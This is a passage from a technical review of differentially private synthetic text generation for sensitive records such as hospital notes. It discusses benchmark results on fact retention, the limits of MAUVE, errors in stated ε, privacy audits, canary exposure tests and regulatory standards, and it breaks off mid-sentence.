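Developers may be able to reduce the harm. Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues tested private training on four tasks in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022). Privacy widened the gaps between groups in ordinary training but narrowed them when the training method gave priority to the groups with the worst results. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found such techniques almost entirely absent from medical projects, and most of the studies it covers report fairness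 at only one privacy level. A hospital therefore has to measure the gaps on its own patients. *SynthTextEval* (2025) is an open-source toolkit for evaluating synthetic text in fields such as health care and law, and data owners can run it on their own data.

### Which uses the numbers support

Private synthetic notes are already good enough for testing software. A record system or search tool needs notes with realistic sections, lengths and vocabulary, which Term2Note provides at ε = 2 to 8. Medical errors in the notes, such as something wrongly listed as an antibiotic, do no harm in such a test.

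The synthetic notes are also useful for training simple classifiers when the classes are few, common and plainly named in the text, as with the three diagnosis codes and the causes of death. A hospital that needs only one classifier should probably train it directly on the real notes, since direct training beat training on ordinary synthetic notes at every ε that Dufour and Duncan tried. With ten or more codes, a hospital using synthetic notes should expect much worse performance and test the classifier on real notes before anyone relies on it.

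The results do not support using synthetic notes to estimate an effect, such as how much a drug raises the risk of readmission. None of these studies compared such estimates from real and synthetic notes. A classifier's accuracy is also weak evidence that an estimate would be right, because the classifier can score well on common diagnoses even if the synthetic notes link diagnoses to the wrong symptoms.

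They also don't support research on rare diseases. No study here tested codes outside the 50 most common, which make up about 1% of the codes in MIMIC-III, and scores were poor even on those. Better models may write more convincing accounts of a rare disease, but if only ten of 50,000 patients have it, nearly everything in those accounts would come from the medical literature rather than from the hospital's own patients.

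## Does private fine-tuning pass on what the records say, or only how they look?

A synthetic note about a rare disease can be accurate even if the model learned nothing about that disease from the hospital's patients. Most of the successes reported so far are open to the same doubt, because the base model could often do the task before any private training. The clearest case is film reviews, which *CONTINUOUSBENCH* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) used to test the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, an open Google model. The model correctly classified 94.2% of reviews as positive or negative from an instruction alone, 95.9% after training on private synthetic reviews at ε = 10, and 97.0% after training on real ones. Training on real reviews added only 2.8 points, which leaves little room for a private method to show that it passed anything on.

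Many earlier tests also used a large model to write the synthetic text and a much smaller one to learn from it. Kurakin and colleagues' generator had 8 billion weights, while their BERT classifier had about 110 million. A small model can improve by learning general knowledge from a larger model's text, even if the private records contributed nothing.

### Facts the model cannot already know

Liu and colleagues built two collections of about 200,000 records each, containing facts the model could not have seen in pretraining. One describes an invented world of creatures called Geminon, modelled on Pokémon. Each creature has attributes such as a type, a weight and an ability. In the main test, about 200 articles mention each fact, for example that Boreling is an ice type. The other collection contains news published after Gemma's training data ended. One question is who the match referee was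 when India played Pakistan at cricket on 14 September 2025, and 648 articles support the answer. The main news test uses only questions with at least 200 supporting articles.

Differential privacy doesn't rule out learning facts that many records share. At ε = 10 per record, the bound for 200 records together is ε = 2,000.

The same base model also has to generate the synthetic collection and be trained on it, so any improvement must come from the records. The researchers fine-tune Gemma privately with LoRA, sample a synthetic collection from it, train a fresh copy of Gemma on that collection and then ask that copy the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 4-billion-weight model.

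| What the model trained on | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real text | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic text, no privacy | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 100 | 13.7 (appendix: 3.8) | 20.6 (appendix: 25.9) |
| Synthetic text, ε = 10 | 3.9 (appendix: 2.9) | 5.8 (appendix: 19.6) |
| Real text, private training, ε = 100 | 4.3 | 27.5 |
| Real text, private training, ε = 10 | 2.5 | 21.3 |

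The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for the private synthetic results. The difference hardly matters for the invented creatures, since private training loses nearly everything in both sets. For news at ε = 10, private synthetic text made the model worse than no training in one set and slightly better in the other. The appendix figures are probably right, because they match a separate breakdown of the same results.

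Without privacy, the synthetic text passed on almost everything in the real articles, so synthetic text is clearly not the obstacle. For the last two rows, Liu and colleagues skipped the synthetic text and trained the answering model privately on the real articles, and it did about as badly. Most of the facts are lost during private training, before the model generates any text.

Private Evolution, which uses votes from the private records to select model-generated texts, passed on none of the facts in those records. With the 1-billion-weight Gemma and 20,000 synthetic texts at ε = 10, accuracy was 0.2% on the creatures and 9.2% on news, compared with 1.0% and 9.6% for the untrained model. Voting couldn't help because none of the candidate texts contained the facts. For example, one selected news story wrongly gave Taylor Swift's birthplace as Swansea, Wales.

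### How MAUVE can stay high while the facts disappear

The private Geminon articles scored acceptably on MAUVE, the usual measure of similarity to real text. Their score was 0.73 at ε = 10, compared with 0.83 for non-private synthetic text and 0.87 between two separate samples of the real articles.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed the score to catch two faults at once: text that no person would write, and kinds of human text that a model never writes. A program turns each real and synthetic text into an embedding and sorts all the embeddings into clusters. It then counts the share of real texts in each cluster, $P$, and the share of synthetic texts, $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them would be infinite if one collection had a cluster that the other lacked, so the program compares each with a mixture, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. For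 every λ between 0 and 1 it plots the point

$$\left(e^{-c\,D(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, and it equals 1 only if $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

The formula uses only the cluster shares. If a city's synthetic requests contained too many heating complaints, $Q$ would differ from $P$ and the score would fall. But the score would barely change if every heating complaint named the wrong housing block, because each would probably land in the same cluster as before. Similarly, an article that wrongly calls Boreling a fire type would probably still be grouped with other articles about Geminons.

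Several studies confirm that the clusters are coarse. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) replaced the usual embeddings with a plain average of word vectors, which ignores word order, and the scores agreed with human ratings about as well as before. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that the clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several kinds of surface change. However, *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) lists switched sentences, which disrupt coherence, among the errors that MAUVE can miss with some embeddings.

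The MAUVE score can also drop for reasons that have little to do with content. *GEMCo* (2026) split a set of real counselling messages at the median length, and the short half scored only 0.06 against the long half. Private training tends to shorten text, so part of a low score may reflect length. The score also rises with the number of texts compared. Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *ACTG-ARL*, point out that many earlier papers inflated it with weak embedding models and cut long texts off after 128 or 256 tokens. A MAUVE score can be interpreted only by comparison with others computed in the same way, preferably including one for real text against real text.

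On news, MAUVE fell from 0.74 without privacy to 0.43 at ε = 10, so it does reflect some of the damage from private training. But it doesn't track the facts closely enough to replace a test of them.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text, is no more reliable as a sign that the model has learned what the records say. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including articles on science and AI that were newer than the model's pretraining data. The private model had better perplexity than the non-private one on many of the science topics, but it made more false statements across the topics.

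Their private models also made up details where they had failed to learn something, so a researcher reading a private synthetic note can't tell which details came from patients. Human raters checked AI articles that an automatic fact-checker had scored relatively well, and found that the source supported 54% of the statements from the non-private model but only 32% of those from the model trained at ε = 16.

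### Clipping or noise?

Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping causes the model to learn the style of the articles at the expense of their facts. Names and numbers are harder for the model to predict than ordinary words, so they tend to produce larger gradients, which clipping reduces the most.

This can't be the whole explanation. DP-SGD clips the gradient of a whole record, so it shrinks the part used to learn the name and the part used to learn the style by the same factor. Clipping can reduce the influence of a record with many words the model predicts poorly, compared with a more predictable record, but nearly every Geminon article has many such words.

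Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) separated the two steps in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, repeating each 1 to 50 times, and then tried to make the models complete them.

| Planted details recovered (%) | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, ε = 5 |
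|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, 20 repeats | 94.7 | 38.7 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, 50 repeats | 61.7 | 83.3 | 0 |

With 50 repeats, the clipped Llama revealed every planted detail. Clipping delayed learning in some models and had no effect or sped it up in others, while adding noise stopped it in every model, with no details recovered in 9,600 attempts. Noor and colleagues used a much looser clipping norm than Liu and colleagues, and an email address is not quite like a fact worded differently in 200 articles. Still, the result suggests that noise is the main obstacle. The theory in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) is consistent with this, since its limits on the error grow faster with noise for rare kinds of data than for common ones.

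The earlier formula for signal against noise, $m\,a\,q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, shows roughly how large the problem is, with $m$ now the number of records that contain the fact. Liu and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps with batches of about 512, so $q \approx 0.0026$, and ε = 10 then requires a noise multiplier of about 0.5. If $a$, the share of a clipped gradient that teaches the fact, is again 0.01, the ratio is 0.6 for a fact in 200 records and 1.7 for one in 600. The style of the articles appears in all 200,000, so its signal is far above the noise.

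The formula also helps explain why even ε = 100 achieved so little. At these levels, ε rises much faster than the noise falls. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, over 15 passes through the data. Raising ε from 13 to 108 only reduced the noise multiplier from 0.7 to 0.3. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in every pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. The test had only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are unreliable.

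### How many records does a fact need?

The news questions vary in how many articles support them, so it is possible to look for a threshold. Liu and colleagues report results for all questions with more than a given number of supporting articles. Subtracting one group from the next gives the accuracy in each range, again using the appendix figures for the 4-billion-weight model.

| Supporting articles | Questions | No training | Synthetic, ε = 10 | Synthetic, ε = 100 | Synthetic, no privacy | Real text |
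|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 855 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 27.7 | 43.0 |
| 200–399 | 294 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| 400–599 | 133 | 12.8 | 21.8 | 25.6 | 72.2 | 75.9 |
| 600–799 | 79 | 16.5 | 20.3 | 36.7 | 84.8 | 92.4 |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7 | 40.7 | 63.0 | 94.4 | 88.9 |

Private synthetic text taught the model almost nothing about facts supported by fewer than 400 articles. Liu and colleagues found that a gain emerges at about 600 articles, and at ε = 10 it is clear only above 800, or 0.4% of the collection. The invented facts have about 200 articles each, so they fall in the range where private training on news also failed. To be cautious, the researchers counted an article as support only if showing it to a model led to the right answer, so the true thresholds are probably somewhat higher.

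The figure of 600 may not hold in other setups. The experiments used LoRA on models with 1 and 4 billion weights, and the smallest version of each collection. The batches were also small for private training. By the same formula, batches 16 times as large would raise the ratio of signal to noise five- or sixfold at ε = 10, for about 16 times the computation. That might be enough for facts with 200 records, though no one has shown this. Several of the people who created the benchmark work on private fine-tuning at Google, so the pessimistic result doesn't come from rivals of the method.

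### Facts about the world and facts about frequencies

A hospital mostly doesn't face the problem of teaching a model about Geminon, because Gemma already knows, for example, that a stent treats a blocked artery. Private fine-tuning only has to get the model to express such knowledge in the hospital's style. Liu and colleagues argue that a method hasn't preserved the notes in any meaningful sense if it can't answer basic questions about a condition described in thousands of them. That's right, but for most conditions the medical literature would supply the answers anyway.

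The benchmark is directly relevant to the new and local details that public text lacks, such as a ward's private abbreviations. Few of those details appear in 600 notes.

Many users want frequencies, though, such as the share of patients living alone who are readmitted within a month. For these, 200 records can be enough, because the noise that protected the readmission counts earlier, at ε ≈ 0.34, would change a count of 200 by only about 5%. Yet 200 records at ε = 10 were too few to teach a model that Boreling is an ice type. Counting works with fewer records because someone decides in advance what to count, whereas a language model would have to pick the fact out of the text without being told that it matters.

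Generated text doesn't automatically match the frequencies in the original data, as Yue and colleagues' Van Gogh reviews showed. Hu and colleagues therefore first use a language model to fill in a table with each record's attributes, such as the main condition. AIM, the count-based method for tables, then produces a private synthetic version of that table, and a privately fine-tuned Gemma with 1 billion weights writes a text to fit each synthetic row.

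They tested this on 240,000 patient descriptions at ε = 1 and 4. The attribute distributions matched the real ones better than with plain private fine-tuning, Private Evolution or the topic-guided method of Tan and colleagues, and they report about a 50% improvement over earlier work. The descriptions come from published case reports, so many of them may have been in Gemma's pretraining data. Private training also made the model worse at following the attributes it was given. A second training stage is mainly meant to repair this, and partly to produce better text. The same sequence of steps also works outside text. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* (2025) fits a model to private counts of people's browsing interests, including which interests occur together, and its synthetic histories closely match those statistics.

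Counting doesn't preserve unexpected facts. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) tries to keep facts as well by grouping related records and using private inference to write texts that a program can look up later. Some of the published examples keep the essential information, but others, written from small groups of records, lose it, so this method also needs many supporting records in each group.

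### Does at least the structure survive?

Private training preserved form in the Geminon results, but Wang, Reis and colleagues (2025) show in *Struct-Bench* that it can lose form as well as content. They tested seven collections whose records have a fixed structure, such as conversations in which a person and a chatbot take turns, or peer reviews with replies attached. For each collection they wrote a grammar, a set of rules for which parts a record must have and in what order, and counted how many synthetic records matched it. They also measured coverage, the share of real records that have a synthetic record close to them in meaning.

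| Method (ε = 4 where private) | Chats: valid (%) | Chats: coverage (%) | Peer reviews: valid (%) | Peer reviews: coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned without privacy | 53 | 66 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-2, private fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2, private fine-tuning with instructions | 55 | 31 | 8 | 18 |
| GPT-2, Private Evolution | 57 | 33 | 10 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, Private Evolution | 86 | 15 | 19 | 2 |
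| GPT-4o, zero-shot prompt | 87 | 26 | 17 | 3 |

Plain private fine-tuning produced no valid record in any of the seven collections. The test was harsh because the model, GPT-2, was old and small and couldn't learn the peer-review format even without privacy, and two of the collections had only 3,000 records each. The stated guarantee is also wrong in one detail, because Wang and colleagues set δ to 0, which Gaussian noise can't satisfy.

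The third row is more encouraging. Once the instructions described the format, the privately fine-tuned GPT-2 did about as well as Private Evolution with the same model. As with Afonja and colleagues' tables, the owner has no reason to use privacy budget to teach a format they can publish.

Repairing records after generation also helps. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 correct badly formatted chats produced by Private Evolution. Together with a change in how variations were written, this raised the share of valid records from below 60% to as much as 94%. But a repair can distort the meaning, as in one of their examples, where the model put the chatbot's answer into the person's question to fix the format.

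GPT-4o has the opposite weakness. When it generated peer reviews through Private Evolution, 98% were close to some real review, but together they covered only 2% of the real collection. The prompted records were again plausible but too alike, even after ten rounds of private votes.

### What is left of the case against prompting

A prompt with nothing from the records gives a model no way to distinguish one hospital from another. Similarly, Gemma scored only 1.1% on the invented creatures without training on the articles. But private fine-tuning on all 200,000 articles still produced only a few per cent correct answers at ε = 10. To learn what is particular to the records, a model needs access to them, and each fact must also appear in enough records to stand out from the noise.

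If a drug reaction appears in only ten notes, a privately fine-tuned model will reflect it about as poorly as a model given a zero-shot prompt. The fine-tuned model may be more misleading because it writes in the hospital's own style. Fine-tuning is worthwhile for patterns that run through a large part of the collection, such as how doctors phrase things and which complaints tend to occur together. If the owner of the records knows which numbers matter, noisy counts are cheaper and more accurate than either method. The owner can also put those counts in a prompt for the strongest commercial model available without further privacy loss.

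## Does the privacy guarantee hold in practice?

When a hospital publishes ε = 4 for its fine-tuned model, the privacy guarantee to its patients can still fail. The training code may not match the privacy calculation, so that the true ε is higher. The ε may also be correct but cover less than patients suppose, for instance because it doesn't account for what the base model learned before the hospital used it. Even a correct ε with the right coverage is only an upper limit on leakage, so the hospital still has to measure how much actually leaks.

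### When the stated ε is wrong

A common error is to shuffle the records and take them in order but calculate ε as if each batch had been sampled at random. With 50,000 records and batches of 1,000, one pass over the data takes 50 steps. Under random sampling, the ferry engineer's note has a 36% chance of missing all 50 batches ($0.98^{50}$). With shuffling, an attacker can rely on the note being in exactly one batch per pass.

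Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the effect with a privacy audit. Auditors train a model many times, sometimes with a target record and sometimes with a blank in its place, and an attack guesses which it was. Rearranging the earlier limit on membership inference gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If an attack detects the record 20% of the time with 1% false alarms, ε must be at least 3, even if the developer calculated 1. The auditors use cautious confidence limits for both rates so a lucky run doesn't inflate the result. An audit can prove that a stated ε is too low but not that it is correct, because a better attack might reveal more leakage.

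| How the program forms batches | Stated ε | ε measured by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, batches of 100 | 1.0 | at least 3.46 |
| Shuffling, batches of 1,000 | 1.0 | at least 0.96 |
| Shuffling only part of the data at a time | 0.1 | at least 0.29 |
| Forming fixed batches, then shuffling their order | 0.1 | at least 1.00 |

The gaps appeared in small image classifiers, mostly with small batches and attackers who had considerable inside knowledge. Private fine-tuning of language models uses large batches, so the gaps there are probably smaller. But Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Scalable DP-SGD* that, for a simplified version of training, substantial gaps remain over several passes through the data. Earlier proofs covered only one pass.

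They also developed a practical way to sample randomly from very large datasets, and Google used a version of it to pretrain VaultGemma. The program pads batches that are too small and trims those that are too large. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that padding made up less than 2% of the total, so speed is a weak reason to shuffle the data instead. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale programs still shuffle.

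To save computing, programs often pack texts, joining them into one stream and cutting it into sequences of equal length. This causes a different error, because DP-SGD then treats each sequence as one item. The average MIMIC-IV discharge note, at about 3,360 tokens, would fall across four or five sequences of 1,024 tokens, so an ε of 2 per sequence becomes 8 or 10 for the note. The actual guarantee may be weaker still, because removing a note shifts all the text after it and so changes later sequences too. In their Wikipedia experiments, Ramesh and colleagues instead made each document its own unit, which suits collections where every document belongs to a different person.

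Developers also understate ε, sometimes by a factor of two or three, when they don't count the training runs they used to choose settings. The software may be faulty too, and Ganev and De Cristofaro list several subtle bugs in well-reviewed privacy libraries. An audit is the best way to catch such bugs, since a faulty program usually outputs the ε it was meant to achieve.

### What the base model had already learned

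Private fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody else pretrained, usually without any privacy protection. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights after pretraining. The guarantee for the hospital's notes is then

$$\Pr[M(D, \theta_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D', \theta_0) \in S] + \delta$$

The guarantee compares fine-tuning with and without a given record in $D$, and both runs start from the same pretrained weights $\theta_0$. If a local newspaper reported the engineer's heart attack and the pretraining text included the report, removing his note from $D$ would not remove the report's effect on $\theta_0$. The fine-tuned model could repeat the report word for word without violating the guarantee.

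In *Position* (2022, final version 2024), a paper on public pretraining, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini question whether a model pretrained on text scraped from the web should count as private. They argue that advertising it as "private" could harm people and weaken public trust in differential privacy. They also doubt that standard tests show how well such models will handle sensitive records, which may be rare on the web. Finally, they warn that people may have to send private data to another company to use the largest models, which benefit most from pretraining but are too big for users to run themselves.

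Defenders of the approach usually argue that it works. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a review of the field, cites language models that lost only a modest amount of quality in private fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' restaurant task, private training did far worse without pretraining. The objection about sending data away is also weaker now that a hospital can run open models with several billion weights on its own server.

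Neither reply resolves the objection to the word "private". A hospital's notes are rarely on the web, so the guarantee covers disclosure by the hospital, which is the protection its patients rely on. The hospital should describe the model as private with respect to those notes, not simply as private. The distinction matters more for the engineer, whose brother's obituary may be online, than for a patient about whom nothing is public.

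### Pretraining with privacy

VaultGemma avoids the problem by applying DP-SGD to pretraining as well. Google trained it on the same mixture of 13 trillion tokens as the earlier Gemma 2. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 TPU chips, with about 518,000 sequences per batch. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens.

| Correct answers (%) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
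|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private pretraining now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The largest loss is in general knowledge, as expected if noise mainly erases facts that appear in few texts. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 was trained on a different mixture of text. Ramesh and colleagues note that VaultGemma has no exactly matched non-private counterpart.

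The researchers ran the usual 50-token memorisation test on about a million passages from the training data. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even when the test allowed for small differences, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some.

However, VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each piece of text rather than to each person. Long documents span several sequences, and the training mixture repeats some documents up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. A short document that appears seven times therefore has a bound of ε = 14, and a person mentioned on hundreds of web pages has no meaningful bound. Private pretraining therefore answers only part of Tramèr and colleagues' objection, and it makes the model considerably less capable. A hospital could fine-tune VaultGemma privately on its notes, but for most tasks the resulting model would be much weaker than one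 fine-tuned from an ordinary model.

### Tests on specialist records

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) built the *SYNBENCH* benchmark to test whether private generators work on text unlike the web, and whether overlap with pretraining data inflates their measured performance. Its nine datasets (four from health care, three from finance and two from law) range in size from 620 hospital discharge summaries to 10,301 sentences from cancer research. The methods tested include private fine-tuning and Private Evolution, mostly with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion weights, at ε from 0.5 to 4.

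The table shows results for the 1-billion-weight model. Each figure is a classifier's micro-F1 score on real text after training on the data named in the column. The last column instead shows the score from always giving the most common answer.

| Dataset | Real text | Fine-tuning, no privacy | Fine-tuning, ε = 4 | Private Evolution, ε = 4 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC discharge summaries | 76.3 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 52.5 |
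| Patients' posts about side effects | 82.1 | 71.3 | 43.1 | 61.3 | 41.8 |
| Cancer research sentences | 74.0 | 53.0 | 16.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Asylum decisions | 65.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| European Union laws | 89.9 | 63.4 | 35.9 | 57.3 | 36.1 |

No private method came close to real text on every dataset, and none was best on all of them. On the asylum decisions, no private method was clearly better than always giving the most common answer. Larger models produced more useful text without privacy, but with privacy they did so only on some datasets. The similarity score MAUVE reached 0.96 for the MIMIC summaries without privacy, but was close to zero on most datasets with privacy.

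The size of the datasets probably explains much of this. Only one has more than 10,000 records, the level above which Ponomareva and colleagues prefer private fine-tuning. The benchmark is therefore a good guide for the owner of a small specialist collection but not for a city with a million service requests. Private inference also failed on small collections. When Sun and colleagues tried it on the 5,102 posts about side effects, the privacy budget ran out before the model had written enough text to represent the collection.

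Overlap was measured by searching a large public collection of web text for exact copies of the private records. Datasets with more copies tended to get higher MAUVE scores under differential privacy (a rank correlation of 0.76). Even the posts about side effects, which researchers can obtain only under a data agreement, had an estimated overlap of 9.5%.

Such a correlation could have other causes, so they ran a controlled experiment with OLMo-2, a model whose pretraining data is public. They built private training sets of 4,000 cancer research sentences, varied the share that OLMo-2 had already seen from 0% to 100%, and trained 303 generators with differential privacy at ε = 4. They then scored classifiers trained on the generators' output, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and training on the real sentences scores 100%. Scores rose from 39–44% with no prior exposure to 43–45% with full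 exposure. Prior exposure therefore inflates results, but only by 1.3 to 3.4 points here. The much larger differences between datasets must come mostly from other factors, such as size and difficulty.

### Does a membership signal break the guarantee?

Sun and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks that used only the synthetic text. Such an attack generally checks whether a particular real record looks more likely given the synthetic records than given other text of the same kind. They targeted the most unusual records because these are the easiest to detect.

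The reported attack signals are measurable even at ε = 0.5, which is mostly what the definition of differential privacy allows. The AUC of an attack is the chance that it ranks a record that was in the data above one that wasn't. When δ is negligible, the AUC can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$, which is also the limit on how certain an attacker who starts at 50% can become. This limit is 0.62 at ε = 0.5 and 0.98 at ε = 4. On the posts about side effects, the attack scored 0.58 at ε = 0.5, which is within the limit, and 0.39 at ε = 4, which is worse than guessing. Since a larger ε can't make a method more private, the difference between the two scores is probably due to chance. Without differential privacy, the attack reached 0.82 on one set of financial news.

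A stricter check used every point along the curve of detections against false alarms. In 5 of 32 combinations of dataset, method and ε, at least one point implied an ε above the stated one. In four of those five, this happened only at the ends of the curve, where each estimate depends on about five records. In the fifth, the implied ε was about 0.1 above the stated ε of 0.5.

Chance is a better explanation for the excess than exposure in pretraining, which Sun and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. All 50 repeats of each attack drew on the same pool of about 150 records, so a quirk of that pool would recur. Exposure in pretraining can't explain the excess by itself, because the base model is the same whether or not the target is in the private data, and ε limits the difference that including the target can make. A fault in the code or the accounting is also possible. The results are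 a good reason to audit these programs more thoroughly, but they don't show that differential privacy fails.

### Planted secrets in patient records

Another way to audit a model is to plant invented details, called canaries, in its training data, as Yue and colleagues did with their reviews. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (October 2026), Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with current models and simulated patients. They generated 5,000 records with names, addresses, diagnoses and drugs, then added 100 invented patients who each took a drug with a made-up name, such as Mabsartinib. They included 20 of these patients once each, and the others 4, 16, 32 or 64 times.

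After training, they gave the model each invented patient's record up to the made-up drug, and ranked the true name among 6,301 candidates by the probability the model gave it. The exposure of a name with rank $r$ is

$$E = \log_2 6301 - \log_2 r$$

Exposure is 12.6 bits if the true name ranks first, and averages about 1.4 bits if the ranking is random. The researchers compared training on the original records with training on copies stripped of names and addresses by software, and on copies rewritten by another language model. For the "careful" rewrites, that model was instructed to replace any rare detail that might identify the patient.

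| Training method | Qwen3.5-4B: average exposure | Qwen3.5-4B: ranked first | gpt-oss-20b: average exposure | gpt-oss-20b: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| Names and addresses removed | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| Plain rewrite by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| Careful rewrite by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
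| Careful rewrite by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 24% | 4.03 | 6% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen reproduced a drug name 16% of the time if the name had appeared once in the training data, and 99% of the time if it had appeared 64 times. With DP-SGD, the probability of reproducing it stayed below one in 100 billion at every level of repetition. The formal bound for 64 copies is ε = 512, which would permit almost any leak, so the measured protection was far stronger than the guarantee.

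Part of the reason is that the private models learned little. With 7,340 records, batches of about 512 and two passes over the data, training took only about 29 updates. The private models also predicted new patient records less well than most of the other models. Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, although private training usually needs a different one, so a better-tuned run might have learned more and perhaps leaked more. The test was also small. Only 20 drug names appeared just once, and finding no leak among 20 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 14%.

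The researchers conclude that careful rewriting offers the best balance between privacy and ability. Five of the six authors work at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. The test also suits this method unusually well, because the secret is a strange drug name and the model is instructed to replace strange details. In one published example, the rewrite changed the patient's name, age and address but kept her housing problems, miscarriage, heart disease and trouble with the law. A neighbour might still recognise her, and the exposure score wouldn't reflect that risk. The rewrite also changed her bypass operation to a different heart procedure, which would mislead a researcher.

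Rewriting has no worst-case limit either. After careful rewriting, Qwen still had a 0.5% chance of reproducing the most exposed of the 20 drug names that appeared 16 times, compared with about one in 100 billion for the next most exposed name. The best results also required sending every record to a commercial model, which many hospitals may not be allowed to do. When the small Qwen model, which can run on a hospital's own server, did the rewriting, a quarter of the names ranked first.

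### What regulators accept

No American or European health-privacy or data-protection law sets an ε at which records are safe to release. In the United States, HIPAA allows health records to be released as de-identified under either the Safe Harbor rule or expert determination. Expert determination requires a qualified expert to conclude that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, and to document the analysis. Neither rule mentions differential privacy. A hospital releasing notes generated by a differentially private model would most naturally use expert determination, with ε and the results of attacks as evidence, because the notes can contain names and dates that a Safe Harbor check would flag even if they belong to nobody.

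The GDPR, the data protection law of the European Union and, in similar form, the United Kingdom, covers only information about identifiable people, so truly anonymous information is exempt. Regulators consider whether someone could single out a person, link records about them, or infer something new about them. The British regulator, the ICO, requires the chance of identification to be "sufficiently remote" and asks what a competent and motivated intruder could do with reasonable means. It also suggests combining differential privacy with synthetic data to protect outliers. The European Data Protection Board wants assessments of AI models to consider direct access to the model as well as its output.

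Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that synthetic data without further protection fails this standard, while differential privacy can meet it if the developer applies it properly and the context is suitable. Some lawyers treat all synthetic data as anonymous, while others want to decide case by case. The attacks on non-private generators contradict a claim by a European Commission research centre that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible". Ganev and De Cristofaro write about tables, so their conclusion is less certain for free text, where one person's details can appear in another person's record.

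Training uses personal data even if the resulting model is anonymous, so the hospital needs a legal basis for the training itself. It should also repeat its risk assessment as attacks improve.

### What to publish beside ε

Along with ε, the owner should report δ, the privacy unit, the maximum number of records one person could contribute, how the program sampled batches, and which privacy accounting method it used. The owner should also state whether ε covers the hyperparameter search and any noisy counts. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tracking every later use of the synthetic data. A record of these uses would help the owner identify which products depend on a release if its ε turns out to be wrong.

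Pilgram and colleagues' expert panel also wanted to measure how well an attacker can tell who was in the data and how well an attacker can infer a sensitive attribute. The second measurement needs a comparison with people who were not in the data, since an attacker may guess their attributes just as well. The panel asked for results that cover all records, not just selected vulnerable ones, and that are averaged over several synthetic datasets, with the variation reported. But an average over all records can hide a serious leak about a few unusual patients, so the owner should also report the results for those patients separately.

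These test results come from the real records and can themselves leak, as the vendors' similarity scores did. The owner should publish only a few summary figures, add noise to them and include them in the total ε. For the hospital with 50,000 notes, a short statement could read:

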